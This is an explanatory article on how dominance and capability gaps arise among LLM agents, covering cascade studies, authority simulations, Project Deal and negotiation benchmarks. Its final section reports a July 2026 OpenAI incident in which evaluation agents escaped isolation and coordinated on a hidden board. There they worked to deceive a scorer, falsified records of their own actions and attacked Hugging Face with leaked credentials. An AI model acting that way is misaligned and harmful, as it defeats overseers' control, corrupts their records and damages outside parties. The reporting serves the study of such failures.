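| 8 | 17% | 0.20 |
| 32 | 21% | 0.25 |
| 128 | 23% | 0.31 |
| 512 | 29% | 0.39 |

In the largest groups, about 51 agents made 29% of the contributions, nearly three times an equal share. The other agents made 71%, so "elite" is a rather strong word. The paper's figure of 4% for the top agent's share in groups of eight must be wrong or mean something else, because the most active of eight agents always makes at least 12.5% of the contributions.

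Venkatesh and Cui compare these shares with perfect equality, but even identical agents would contribute somewhat unequally by chance. If the members of a large group contribute at random and average ten contributions each, the Gini coefficient will be about 0.18. If they average two each, it will be about 0.39, the same as in the groups of 512, and the top 10% will make about 24% of the contributions. How far the measured concentration exceeds chance therefore depends on how many claims the average agent made.

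The evidence for a mechanism is more informative. Venkatesh and Cui propose that agents prefer to build on claims that others have already built on, a process known as preferential attachment. If claim $i$ has been used $x_i$ times, the probability that an agent picks it next is

$$P(i)=\frac{x_i^{\beta}}{\sum_j x_j^{\beta}}.$$

Past use makes no difference when $\beta=0$, while at $\beta=1$ a claim with ten uses is ten times as likely to be picked as a claim with one. The estimate for GPT-4o-mini was 0.16, which makes the claim with ten uses only about 1.4 times as likely to be picked. The effect of this mild preference can accumulate over many steps, and an agent whose claim gets picked up early may stay involved as others respond to it. Across the experimental conditions, the estimated $\beta$ correlated at 0.97 with the top 10%'s share of the work.

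This pattern could also arise without preferential attachment if some claims are better than others. A claim's quality would explain both why it had many earlier uses and why agents keep returning to it. To separate the two explanations, an experimenter could show identical claims to several groups of agents while randomly varying how often each claim appears to have been used.

Concentration varied with the network's structure. With GPT-4o-mini, the top 10% of agents made 17% of the contributions in a chain, 21% in a hierarchy and 32% in a star. Their share was also 32% in fully connected groups, where no agent has a better position than the others, so concentration doesn't require a central position. Groups of stronger models were generally more concentrated too. The top 10%'s share was 25% with GPT-4o-mini and 14% with the smallest Qwen model. This comparison is between groups, so it doesn't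 show that the stronger agents within a group dominate.

Venkatesh and Cui also tested an intervention. They had found that large cascades contain many delegations and contradictions but few merges. Merges made up 19% of the events in a median cascade and 8% in the largest 1%. Among the runs with the most intense activity, 68% failed. Their remedy, deficit-triggered integration, tracks the quantity

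$$\Delta = a\,t^{\beta_c} - M,$$

where $t$ is the number of events since the last forced merge, $M$ is the number of merges, and $a$ and $\beta_c$ come from earlier runs. When $\Delta$ passes a threshold, the system merges the open branches and sends the result to the agents working on that cascade.

This raised task success by amounts ranging from 2.07% for question answering in a chain to 12.34% for planning in densely connected groups. These gains are relative, so at a success rate of 48%, the larger one would be about six percentage points. The extra model calls that produce the merges may account for some of the improvement. The top agents' share also fell, although no agent's model had changed, so their dominance depended at least partly on the rules for combining work.

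### Why a power law is hard to establish

Venkatesh and Cui's subtitle refers to "hidden power laws". A quantity follows a power law if the probability of a value $x$ is proportional to $x^{-\alpha}$. The smaller the exponent $\alpha$, the more common extreme values are. Real groups have limited time and memory, so the paper fits a truncated power law, which falls off faster at large sizes:

$$P(x)\propto x^{-\alpha}e^{-x/x_c}.$$

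The estimated exponent for the total number of events in a cascade was 2.22, so well below the cutoff $x_c$, a cascade twice as large is about $2^{2.22}\approx 4.7$ times as rare. The fit covers cascades with at least eight events, which make up about 30% of all cascades. The largest had 1,320 events. In statistical tests, the truncated power law fitted the data better than an ordinary power law or a log-normal distribution, which also has a long tail.

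This power law describes the sizes of cascades, not the agents' shares of the work. A cascade of 1,000 claims could come from 500 agents that made two claims each, so large cascades are not evidence of an elite. The paper also reports the fits inconsistently. It states that the exponents always lie between 2 and 3, but they range from 1.82 to 3.07 in its breakdown by task and network. It gives the number of cascades as 411,300 in one table and about 170,000 in another.

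Fitting a power law to the contributions of individual agents in a small group would be much harder. The standard error of the usual estimate of $\alpha$ is roughly $(\alpha-1)/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of observations in the tail. With ten agents and an estimate of 2.2, the 95% interval runs from about 1.5 to 2.9, even if all ten belong to the tail. Narrowing it to 0.1 on either side takes about 550 observations. In the example where one agent makes 55 contributions and nine make 5 each, many different curves would fit the data because there are only two distinct values. Log-normal and power-law curves can also look alike over a short range.

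Venkatesh and Cui found that their exponents fluctuated in small groups and settled only at about 64 agents, even with data from many runs. Pooling runs provides more observations, but mixing small and large cascades from different tasks can produce a long tail by itself. That explanation is less likely here because the fits for separate tasks and networks had the same general shape. For a single group of ten agents, the raw counts are more useful than an exponent.

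### Authority among 18 agents

An agent can also dominate by getting others to follow its plans. Ji, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Relational Order in LLM Agent Societies*, simulated a village economy of 18 agents, with two families of six and six unrelated agents. In each of 30 rounds, the agents formed communities, made speeches and proposed how they and up to three others should divide their labour among three resources. Each agent then decided how to divide its own labour. An agent had high authority if the others' decisions were close to what it had proposed to them.

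In the symmetric-skill condition, every group's skills were split 2:2:2 among the three resources. In the complementary-skill condition, the splits were 4:1:1 for one family, 1:4:1 for the other and 1:1:4 for the unrelated agents. Authority remained unequal in both conditions. An agent that made one standard deviation more proposals to others had 0.82 standard deviations more authority with symmetric skills and 0.78 with complementary skills. Adding the number of proposals to the statistical model raised the share of variation it explained from about 10% to about 70%. The complexity of an agent's speeches and its accumulated economic success had no clear independent effect.

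Part of this link follows from the definition, because an agent that proposes nothing to others has zero authority. A match between a proposal and a decision is also weak evidence of influence. An agent gains authority when it tells a specialist to continue with its specialty, even if the specialist would have done so anyway. Such matches were probably common, since the division of labour settled early in the simulation.

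The results do not show whether more skilled agents ranked higher. All groups had the same total skill, and the regressions do not include each agent's skill level. Skill in this simulation also determines how much of a resource an agent produces, rather than how well its model reasons. All the agents in the main experiments ran on DeepSeek-V3, so the results show that lasting differences in authority can form among agents that use the same model.

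In the symmetric condition, agents who felt closer to their community had more authority, but only if they were family members. This effect mostly disappeared once Ji and colleagues accounted for the number of proposals, so family ties may have led some agents to make more proposals. There was no such effect when agents had complementary skills.

Authority also depended on the agents' scaffolding. When Ji and colleagues removed the modules with which agents assessed one another's behaviour and tracked their relationships, average authority fell by 70%, from 0.186 to 0.056, and the share of proposals that agents made to themselves rose from 56% to 86%. With Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, authority fell by 39%. The paper also reports the experiment with GPT-4o-mini, but all the figures for that model in the main comparison are identical to those for DeepSeek-V3. This looks like a copying error, so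 the GPT-4o-mini result should not count as separate confirmation.

### When a strong agent gains or loses in a group

Neither of these studies compared a group with a single agent that had the same resources. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration*, published in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, did so in 260 configurations. They used six benchmarks and models of varying capability from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and held the prompts, tools and computing budgets constant. A single agent competed with four kinds of group:

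- independent agents whose separate outputs the system combined
- a centralized group with a coordinator
- a decentralized group whose members talked to one another
- a hybrid of the centralized and decentralized groups

In the preprint *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025), how well groups did compared with a single agent depended heavily on the task. Centralized groups did 80.8% better on financial analysis, a relative gain that would raise a score of 30% to about 54%. Decentralized groups did 9.2% better on web browsing. On a planning task, where each step depends on the ones before, every kind of group did 39% to 70% worse.

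Financial analysis is easy to divide among separate agents. But splitting a fixed budget leaves each agent with less, and messages between agents omit details that a single agent would have in its context. Mistakes can also spread. Kim and colleagues estimate that groups of independent agents amplified errors 17.2-fold, compared with 4.4-fold for groups with a coordinator that could check the work.

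A single agent's score when working alone was the most reliable predictor of whether a group would help. Once that score exceeded about 45%, adding agents tended to make the result worse, because there was less room for improvement and coordination still added overhead. On SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks, this threshold correctly predicted the effect in 94% of validation configurations. A group is therefore most likely to help a strong agent on a task that the agent usually fails alone and that divides into separate parts. It is likely to hurt if the agent already does well alone or if the steps must be done in order.

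Kim and colleagues call the threshold a practical rule, not a universal law. Their full statistical model correctly predicted the best structure in 87% of configurations not used to fit it, but explained only about 37% of the variation in performance. The theoretical paper *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* (2026) offers a reason for diminishing returns. As a group approaches its saturation point, adding agents helps very little unless the agents communicate better or make less similar mistakes.

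Judging an agent by its group's performance is risky. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, groups running on OpenAI's o3 achieved only 17% of the best possible joint result, while groups running on the weaker o3-mini achieved 50%, although both were instructed to maximize the group's revenue. The researchers automated one side of the agents' communication to separate failures to cooperate from a lack of competence. Several capable models withheld information even though they lost nothing by sharing it. A small reward for sharing helped these models, while an explicit protocol roughly doubled the performance of the less competent ones.

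### Separating position from capability

An agent that speaks early or has many connections can dominate without being better than its peers. Moving agents between positions can show how much of their dominance comes from the position. Suppose a group has one strong agent and nine weaker ones in a star network. The strong agent is in the centre for the first set of runs and trades places with a weaker agent for the second. The table gives invented results for 100 contributions.

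| Contributions by | Strong agent in the centre | Weaker agent in the centre |
|---|---|---|
| The strong agent | 55 | 8 |
| The weaker agent that trades places | 5 | 52 |
| Each of the other eight | 5 | 5 |

The strong agent makes 55 contributions in the centre but only 8 at the edge. The weaker agent makes 52 in the centre, so almost all of the strong agent's dominance comes from its position. If the strong agent had also made 55 contributions from the edge, its dominance would not have depended on its position. With more positions, the experimenter can rotate each agent through all of them, and repeat the runs because chance also affects the counts. Speaking order also needs to be rotated across repeated runs.

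To test whether the underlying model matters, the experimenter swaps the models of the dominant agent and a peer while keeping the positions, prompts and tools the same. If the peer then becomes dominant, the model contributes to dominance. But this could still be because the model writes more or objects more often, not because it is more capable, so the experimenter also needs to test both models alone on the same tasks.

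When all agents share a model, as in Venkatesh and Cui's groups, swapping models between agents changes nothing. The experimenter could instead pause a run, give a peer the leader's context and position, and let the group continue. If the peer then leads, the original lead came from that context and position. An agent at the centre of the discussion may know more about the task, so its advantage could be real until the task ends. In Venkatesh and Cui's experiments, the advantage would end with the run, since the agents kept no memory between runs.

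Neither Venkatesh and Cui nor Ji and colleagues made these swaps within a group. Both studies changed the model for all agents at once, and Venkatesh and Cui also changed the whole network. The results show that dominance can arise among agents with the same model, but not how a more capable agent would perform in the same positions. Kim and colleagues varied both model capability and group structure, but they mainly report how whole groups performed, not each member's share of the work.

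NTT Research's *Can Adding More AI Agents Reduce Performance?* describes groups in which a manager reviews the other agents' opinions and makes the final decision. Making the more capable GPT-5.4 the manager significantly improved the results, so a model's capability can matter even when its position already gives it control over the decision. In the debates in *When Order Matters*, a strong model had less influence when it spoke last instead of first, although its capability was the same.

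## Project Deal: stronger and weaker agents in one market

In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), Claude agents spent a week in December 2025 trading the belongings of 69 employees. In part of the experiment, some agents ran on a weaker model without their owners knowing. Anthropic assigned the models at random, and no agent became more capable through training or experience. The results are therefore evidence about how a capability gap affects the people on either side and how to detect one, but not about how one arises.

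### Four copies of one market

Claude first interviewed each volunteer for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell and buy, at what prices, and how their agent should negotiate. The answers became part of the agent's instructions. Each agent had $100 to spend and traded with the others on Slack, the company's messaging platform. Once trading began, the volunteers could not intervene or approve deals.

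Anthropic ran this market four times in parallel. In Runs A and D, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, the company's leading model at the time. In Runs B and C, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, Anthropic's smallest model, instead. Participants would exchange goods only for the deals in Run A, which they learned after completing a survey about all four runs. In Run A, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, for goods ranging from a snowboard to a bag of 19 ping-pong balls.

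### What the stronger model gained

The table gives the estimated advantage of Opus over Haiku. A p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the estimate if the two models were equally good. The intervals are approximations calculated from the estimates and p-values.

| Outcome | Effect of using Opus | 95% interval | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deals per person | +2.07 | 0.8 to 3.3 | 0.001 |
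| Chance that a listed item sells (percentage points) | +6.6 | −0.2 to 13.5 | 0.057 |
| Seller's price, 44 items sold by both models (dollars) | +3.64 | 0.9 to 6.4 | 0.011 |
| Seller's price, all deals (dollars) | +2.68 | 0.3 to 5.1 | 0.030 |
| Buyer's price, all deals (dollars) | −2.45 | −4.4 to −0.5 | 0.015 |

The mean price was $20.05 and the median was $12, so a difference of two or three dollars matters, although the intervals include much smaller effects. The difference in the chance of a sale is not statistically significant, but its interval runs from no advantage to more than 13 percentage points, so the models may still have differed in how well they found buyers.

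Two extra deals is a lot when the average agent in Run A took part in about 5.4. But participants listed about eight items each, so a 6.6-point higher chance of selling each item amounts to only about half an extra sale per person. The rest of the extra deals were presumably purchases, which are not always a benefit. In Run A, for example, an Opus agent bought its owner the same snowboard he already had. The agents also competed for the same goods, and an item that an Opus agent bought was no longer available to a Haiku agent, so switching everyone to Opus would not give them all two more deals.

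### One item sold by both models

In one run, a Haiku agent sold a broken folding bike for $38. In another, an Opus agent sold the same bike to the same buyer for $65. A lab-grown ruby sold for $35 with Haiku and $65 with Opus. The bike's seller would have had no reason to suspect that the $38 sale was a bad deal, because nothing in the negotiation showed what another agent could have got.

Anthropic chose these examples as illustrations. A single pair of prices is weak evidence because the same model may negotiate differently each time. The fuller comparison uses the 44 items that sold in both mixed runs, once with an Opus seller and once with a Haiku seller. For each item, Anthropic subtracted the Haiku price from the Opus price. The item's condition and its owner's instructions were the same in both runs, so they don't explain the difference. Because models were assigned at random, people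 with more desirable goods were no more likely to get Opus in a given run.

The average difference was $3.64, and its p-value implies a standard deviation of about $9, so Haiku probably got the better price for quite a few items. Even if a participant could see both prices for eight items, their estimate of the average difference would have a standard error of about $3.20, almost as large as the effect. With 44 items, the standard error falls to about $1.40.

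This comparison does not account for the buyer's model, which may also have differed between the two sales. The estimates from all 782 deals do, using the equation

$$\text{price} = \text{item} + \text{run} + 2.68\,S - 2.45\,B,$$

where *S* is 1 if the seller's agent uses Opus and 0 if it uses Haiku, and *B* is the same for the buyer's agent. The first two terms adjust for the item's usual price and for differences between the runs. An item that sells for $20 between two Haiku agents would sell for $22.68 if only the seller had Opus and for $17.55 if only the buyer had it. Between two Opus agents, the price would be $20.23, so the two advantages almost cancel.

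Simple averages can overstate the effect of the buyer's model. Opus sellers received $24.18 on average from Haiku buyers and $18.63 from Opus buyers. This $5.55 gap is more than twice the estimated effect, possibly because the two groups of buyers bought different items. The equation does not remove every problem of this kind, because the agents chose which deals to make. Anthropic notes that the estimates may be too high if Opus agents found better opportunities.

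Participants chose their own negotiating instructions, so the evidence on style is weaker than the evidence comparing models. Sellers who asked for aggressive bargaining got about $6 more per item, but they had also set asking prices about $26 higher. After adjusting for this, Anthropic found no significant effect. Other differences between the people who chose each style could have hidden a real effect, which makes it less certain that the model mattered much more than the instructions.

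In a market where every deal is carried out, an operator cannot have two models sell the same bike. It could still assign models to sellers at random, but it would need many more deals because differences between items would no longer cancel out. The test would also give some customers worse deals. Anthropic avoided this by carrying out only the deals from Run A, where everyone had Opus.

### What the participants noticed

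Participants rated the fairness of individual deals from 1 (unfair to one party) to 7 (unfair to the other). The average was 4.05 for deals by Opus agents and 4.06 for deals by Haiku agents. On a seven-point scale, satisfaction was 0.22 points higher with Opus, a difference well within the range of chance (p = 0.378).

Participants also ranked the four sets of purchases and sales that their agents had made. Of the 28 who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 17 ranked the Opus run higher and 11 the Haiku run. If people had no preference, a split at least this uneven would occur about 34.5% of the time.

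Anthropic concludes that people with the weaker model did not notice their disadvantage. The ranking is weak evidence for this because it covers only 28 people. Even if 70% of people truly preferred the Opus results, a sample of this size would show a statistically significant preference only about half the time. The nearly equal fairness ratings are better evidence, but an average near 4 could also come from deals that seemed unfair in opposite directions.

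People may well not notice a disadvantage of about $2.50 per deal. It adds up to roughly $14 for someone with an average number of deals, and people may care more about which items they end up with. A service that checks only customer satisfaction could easily miss the gap, but comparing prices by model would reveal it.

The setting also limits how far these results apply. The participants were volunteers from Anthropic, which developed both models, and they traded inexpensive goods with colleagues. Anthropic did not make the market especially competitive. The losses could be larger where companies have an incentive to exploit weaker agents, or smaller where standard prices leave little to negotiate.

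### Exchanging roles

In Project Deal, each agent could both buy and sell. When an agent only sells, its lead may come from its role rather than its capability. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026) separated the two by having a stronger and a weaker model swap roles as buyer and seller. The agents negotiated the quantity and total price of a supply contract. The buyer knew whether demand was high or low, but the seller did not. The table shows the buyer's share of the joint profit.

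| | GPT-5.2 buys | GPT-5-mini buys |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 sells | 37.9% | 35.2% |
| GPT-5-mini sells | 52.3% | 41.9% |

GPT-5.2 kept 64.8% of the profit when it sold to GPT-5-mini, a lead of almost 30 percentage points, but only 52.3% when it bought from GPT-5-mini, a lead of less than 5 points. Averaged over both roles, it led by about 17 points. An observer who had seen GPT-5.2 in only one role would have greatly over- or underestimated its advantage.

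GPT-5.2 earned an average of $931 as the seller, while GPT-5-mini earned $680. GPT-5.2 also held out longer, for 2.46 rounds instead of 2.03. Its advantage as a buyer depended on which model was selling. Replacing a GPT-5-mini buyer with GPT-5.2 raised the buyer's share by 10.4 points against a GPT-5-mini seller, but by only 2.7 points against a GPT-5.2 seller.

Among models from different developers, capability poorly predicted which one got the larger share of the profit. When Alibaba's Qwen3-Max negotiated with a copy of itself, the pair achieved 98.7% of the possible joint profit, slightly more than two copies of GPT-5.2 did. But when it sold to the leading OpenAI and Google models, Qwen3-Max kept only 27.3% of the profit. Liang and Xu cannot tell which part of its training caused this. An agent that gives away most of the profit may be unable to bargain harder, or it may be able to but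 usually not do so.

The agents' instructions mattered more than the model. They stated how quickly delay would reduce each side's profit. In the GPT-5.2 and GPT-5-mini pairings, the buyer's share was about 67% when delay cost the seller more and about 26% when it cost the buyer more. In negotiations between copies of the same model, the model's capability tier, these costs and the other experimental settings together explained only about 15% of the variation in the buyer's share. A single negotiation therefore reveals little about which agent is better.

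Some failures, however, are obvious from a single contract. The least capable models agreed to deals that lost money for one party in 19.2% of negotiations, compared with 0.6% for the middle tier and none for the top tier. An automatic check of each party's profit would detect these deals without a second market. It would miss the $38 bike, because the seller made money and the loss was visible only in comparison with another market.

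An evaluator who knows the best possible deal can also detect a gap by comparing each agent's deals with it. *E-Commerce Bench* (2026) does this with agents that run a simulated online business and buy from suppliers whose lowest acceptable prices the evaluator knows. The share of the bargaining range that the buying agent kept varied by 0.204 across 18 models, but by only 0.051 across six kinds of supplier behaviour. The models' ranking still depended on the supplier, and some models moved by as many as 13 places.

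### Help from the owner and knowledge of the other side

Two agents that use the same model can get different deals if one has help. Pan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around*, ran 11,200 negotiations in which both sides used the same model. When the agent on one side could consult a simulated user, that side earned 13.7% more on average than when it had no user to consult. The gain was 7.0% when the user gave real answers only before the negotiation, and it disappeared when the user gave only neutral replies such as "I'll leave it to you".

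GPT-5.6 Terra played the user, so part of the gain may have come from a second model's advice. In either case, the side with the higher payoff did not have a more capable negotiating model. Project Deal avoided this problem by not letting owners help during the negotiations. In an ordinary market, people who pay for a better model may also answer more of its questions, which would make it hard to separate the effect of the model from the effect of the help.

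Knowing what the other side wants seems to help an agent little. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) had two agents negotiate ten terms of a car sale, such as price, colour and warranty. In some trials, one agent received a ranked list of the other's preferences. The researchers scored each agent's outcome from 0 (no better than walking away) to 1 (its ideal contract). When neither agent had the list, buyers averaged 0.650 and sellers 0.446. When only the seller had it, buyers averaged 0.719 and sellers 0.402. The drop for sellers could be due to chance, but there is no sign that the list helped them.

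The agents' written reasoning shows that they understood the list, but they often gave the other side what it wanted without getting anything important in return. The final price depended much more on the first price proposed than on how much either side cared about price. Requiring agents to state what they would give and ask for before each offer did not make the agreements more efficient, and among informed agents it raised the share of negotiations that ended without a deal from 13% to 20%. A test that only measures whether an agent knows what its opponent wants could therefore greatly overrate its negotiating ability.

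Opening prices may also have contributed to the Opus agents' advantage. The Opus agent first asked for $60 for the ruby, and competing buyers raised the price to $65. The Haiku agent asked for $40 and let a buyer talk it down to $35. One item can't show how much opening prices contributed overall, but Anthropic could check this by comparing the first offers for all 44 items.

### Access, quality and number of agents

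*Agentic Inequality* (Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues, 2026) describes three differences that can give some people an advantage over others: whether they can use an agent, how good it is, and how many they can run. Project Deal varied only quality, since every participant had one agent. The paper's definition of quality includes speed, reliability, access to tools and disposition as well as intelligence. For example, a more aggressive agent might get better prices but do worse in customer service.

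The number of agents can matter as much as their quality. Suppose ten sellers would each settle at a price between $15 and $25, with every price equally likely. A buyer whose agent approaches one of them pays $20 on average. A buyer with ten equally capable agents can approach all ten and take the lowest price, which averages about $15.91. This saves $4.09, more than the $2.45 that Opus saved buyers in Project Deal. A single agent could ask all ten sellers in turn, but someone else might buy the item first. Sharp and colleagues caution that extra agents may add little if they are very similar, as in groups that work on one task.

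These differences can also offset one another, because several weaker agents may do better than one strong agent. Even a basic agent could help someone who cannot afford a lawyer or financial adviser. But a person with access in principle may still be unable to use an agent because of its cost, its language or the skills it requires.

Sharp and colleagues propose measuring how agent use varies with income and location, how free and premium agents compare on the same tasks, and how agents of different capability perform against one another. Project Deal is a test of the last kind. It would not show the advantage someone gains by running fifty free agents, and neither it nor a comparison of free and premium agents would count people who have no agent.

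## The OpenAI evaluation agents of July 2026: how one agent's find reached the others

In July 2026, agents at OpenAI passed their advantages on to other agents, whereas in Project Deal the stronger model stayed with the agents Anthropic had given it to. OpenAI had meant to isolate its agents from one another, but many found a way to exchange messages. When one found a weakness at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, hundreds of others joined an attack on the company within hours.

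*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reconstructs what the agents did. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They spent six days at OpenAI and took no payment, but they had free access to its models. OpenAI could redact non-public information. OpenAI published its own technical report on the same day as theirs, 26 August, and they did not check the claims in it.

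### A channel between isolated agents

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a cybersecurity test in which each agent has to break into a target program through one specified weakness and retrieve a piece of data called a flag. Some of the tasks are impossible because the specified weakness does not allow a break-in. The test's developers put the share at 30% to 40%, and OpenAI found that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any model. From 7 July, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on the test with some safeguards switched off, to measure their full ability. Their budgets varied, and many agents ran for several days.

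All these agents could reach one internal service that supplied software packages. On the evening of 8 July, an agent with an impossible task noticed that others were using it too, and left a message there asking for ideas. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 had taken part in the attack on Hugging Face.

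These 1,200 were a small fraction of the agents that OpenAI had launched, and they differed from the rest mainly in their circumstances. According to OpenAI, 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board came from the 22% of all tasks that no model had ever solved, so a given unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as a given solved one. Agents that OpenAI allowed to reason for longer were also more likely to take part. Finding the board is therefore poor evidence of greater capability, since an agent that could solve its task had much less reason to look for help.

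### How one find redirected hundreds of agents

Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce correct flags without doing their tasks. But they had read the ExploitGym paper and believed a scoring model would read their transcripts and reject any flag they had not obtained in the intended way. Most of the activity on the board over the next two days consisted of projects to deceive this scorer.

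On 9 July, the agent that had started the board suggested looking for Hugging Face credentials, because a restricted dataset there might contain useful information. An agent called 38148c took this up, and the next morning it found working credentials that users had exposed on the public internet. (Wijk and colleagues mention two and OpenAI counts 14.) Other agents spent the rest of the day trying to use them, with limited success. The situation changed on 11 July:

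| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| About 04:40 | 38148c finds a flaw that makes a Hugging Face server disclose private data |
| Soon afterwards | A second agent reproduces the find and posts its version, and a third sets up a place on the board to organise the work |
| About 06:00 | The share of agents taking part in the attack starts to rise steeply from about 20% |
| About 12:00 | Hundreds of agents switch from other projects |
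| About 16:00 | An agent called JAN183411 runs its own commands on a Hugging Face server, and most messages on the board now concern the attack |

Of the 533 agents that were active at this time and had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, over 90% joined in, some perhaps only briefly. For about an hour, 38148c could apparently do something its peers could not. Then the posted version let any agent that read it do the same. Reproducing a find from instructions is much easier than making it, so the others gained the tool but not necessarily the skill that produced it.

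A find could easily fail to spread if no agent packaged it for reuse. Wijk and colleagues report that on 9 July at least three agents found ways to falsify parts of the record of their own actions, but none of these methods spread. Then another agent posted a version with code that others could run, and by the end of the day at least 30 agents had falsified part of their records. The investigators are not sure that the packaging explains the difference, because one of the earlier agents stopped running seconds after it succeeded and some of the estimated times may be wrong.

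The personal mailbox, a harmless invention, had a similar history. One agent set up a mailbox on the board on 9 July and announced it, but nobody wrote to it. About five hours later, another agent had the same idea, apparently independently, and began exchanging messages with agents that had the same task. Others later copied the practice. An observer who looked only for the first mailbox would have credited the wrong agent with spreading the idea.

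Direct orders explain only part of why so many agents rushed to join the attack. Wijk and colleagues had a model classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It labelled 97 as wanting information about the scorer or access to it, 89 as wanting solutions or other agents' records, and 25 as following an assignment or a division of labour. An agent could have several motives, and the investigators did not check the labels in detail. Fortune (2026) had reported in July that the agents were looking for answers to the test. In the later analysis, about 60% were mainly interested in the scorer and about 30% in solutions or records, although the two motives were often hard to tell apart.

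About 95% of the attacking agents also ran on the same model. A message that persuades one copy of a model is likely to persuade another, so the roughly 500 agents that took part did not make 500 independent judgements that the find was worth pursuing. However, at least one agent recognised the activity as malicious and decided to stay out of it.

At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment, including all the main coordinators of the attack. The investigators do not know why. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents the next day.

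### Whether the leading agents were more capable

One agent, which called itself PHASEONE[big] (the brackets mark a part of the name that OpenAI redacted), stood out before the attack began. It joined about ten hours after the board started and was soon assigning work to others. Wijk and colleagues estimate that it sent about 10% of all assignments during its active periods, starting near 20% on 9 July and falling to about 5% by 11 July. They also traced the work of 30 randomly chosen agents and found that 9 had received assignments that came from PHASEONE[big], either directly or through other agents. With so small a sample, the true share could be from about 17% to 48%. The assignment percentages are also uncertain, because they compare counts from two different methods of classifying messages.

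This is a high concentration of assignments for one agent in such a large group, but PHASEONE[big] had several advantages that do not depend on capability. The agent that had started the board had the same task and sent PHASEONE[big] a file of its findings and unfinished projects. Its reasoning shows that it did so because PHASEONE[big] had a large budget left and could take over the research. PHASEONE[big] also arrived early, when the board was still small and few other agents were coordinating large projects. Since about 95% of the attackers ran on one model, PHASEONE[big] probably had the same weights as most of the agents it directed.

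Some evidence suggests that PHASEONE[big] coordinated well. It noticed that agents were duplicating one another's work, and it revived a line of experiments that had lapsed. The agents it put in charge recruited others, and one of these experiments eventually revealed part of how the scoring program ran. But PHASEONE[big] did not find the flaw at Hugging Face or lead the attack, and by 13 July no agent had found the general method of deceiving the scorer that PHASEONE[big] was looking for. The evidence fits an ordinary copy with more information, more time and a good position at least as well as it fits a more capable agent.

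Evaluators could tell these explanations apart by giving some fresh copies of the model both the founder's file and the same large budget, and others only one of the two. If most of the copies with both became coordinators, PHASEONE[big] would not have needed any special ability. The investigators could not run such a test because they had no way to query the main model. OpenAI told them that it had deactivated and encrypted the model after the incident, and that its own researchers could not use it either.

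Luck may also explain much of 38148c's lead. If 533 equally capable agents each had a 0.2% chance of finding such a flaw on a given day, the chance that at least one would find it that day would be about 66%. 38148c made two important finds, which seems less likely to be luck, but the first had already led it to work on Hugging Face. OpenAI also describes two agents that independently gained control of the machines running their test environments on 9 July, so more than one agent could make at least that find.

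The agents ran on different models. The main one was an internal research model that OpenAI had trained for persistence and for working with other agents. It was similar in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI has released to the public. About 5% of the attackers ran on Sol, while about 10% of the agents (122 of 1,196) in the largest set of transcripts from the board did. These figures suggest that roughly 30% of the Sol agents on the board joined the attack, compared with about 60% of the others. The difference could come from the models' training, but the Sol agents may also have had smaller budgets or started at different times.

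Agents running GPT-5.6 Sol used what the other model's agents had found. According to OpenAI, one took a credential from the board and used it to read protected data, and another reproduced the method for running commands on a Hugging Face server. Testing GPT-5.6 Sol alone would not have shown what it could do with those discoveries.

### What a group can do that its members cannot

A group of agents can become more capable while every member stays the same, because the group's capability also depends on how its members communicate and divide the work. Wijk and colleagues believe this happened. They think the agents on the board reached several milestones that even a very long-lived agent of similar ability probably could not have reached alone.

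Sharing results can make a group much faster. Suppose a task has three steps, and each agent has a 1% chance per day of completing the step it is on. If 300 agents share their results every evening, the chance that at least one of them completes the current step is about 95% each day, and the group has about an 86% chance of finishing all three steps in three days. If the agents don't share, the chance that any of them finishes in three days is only 0.03%, although each agent is equally capable in both cases.

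This gain in speed does not by itself support the investigators' claim. A lone agent working for 900 days, the same total effort, would have more than a 99% chance of finishing the three steps. Comparisons between groups and single agents therefore need equal budgets, which Kim and colleagues used in their experiments. Speed mattered in practice because the agents at OpenAI had only days, but a slow agent could have caught up with enough time.

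A lone agent could not use the results of some other experiments, however long it ran. Some risked ending the agent's run or making its task impossible to complete. Others could give information only after the agent had submitted its answer and its run was over. A group could use what these experiments revealed, as long as some members accepted the risk. PHASEONE[big] had other agents recruit volunteers for them, often agents that had little budget left or thought the scorer would reject them anyway. Several volunteers crashed or ended their own runs.

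Wijk and colleagues caution that they did not run experiments to measure how hard the milestones were, and that they find it hard to say how much of the coordination helped the agents and how much distracted them. The agents sometimes coordinated badly. One proposed a risky action and gave the others about 40 seconds to object before it went ahead. Others confidently announced wrong theories about when their test environments would restart.

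Their largest project was also based on a mistake. OpenAI had not set up the transcript check that the agents feared, so they could have passed by submitting the flags they had worked out on the first night. Instead, hundreds of agents spent days trying to get around a scorer that did not exist, much as the agents in the AI Village had searched for an invented contact list. It is hard to know whether agents working alone would have done better, since each could have read the same paper and drawn the same conclusion. But the error spread through the board, as useful finds had. New arrivals read there that the scorer was strict, and some agents warned others not to look at the flags at all.

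### When OpenAI noticed

OpenAI had several earlier chances to discover the agents' communication. An internal team had seen agents using an earlier message board around 26 May. OpenAI describes these later signals:

| Date | Signal | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 27 June | An alert about unusual network activity, which staff traced to an ExploitGym run and its message board | On-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop |
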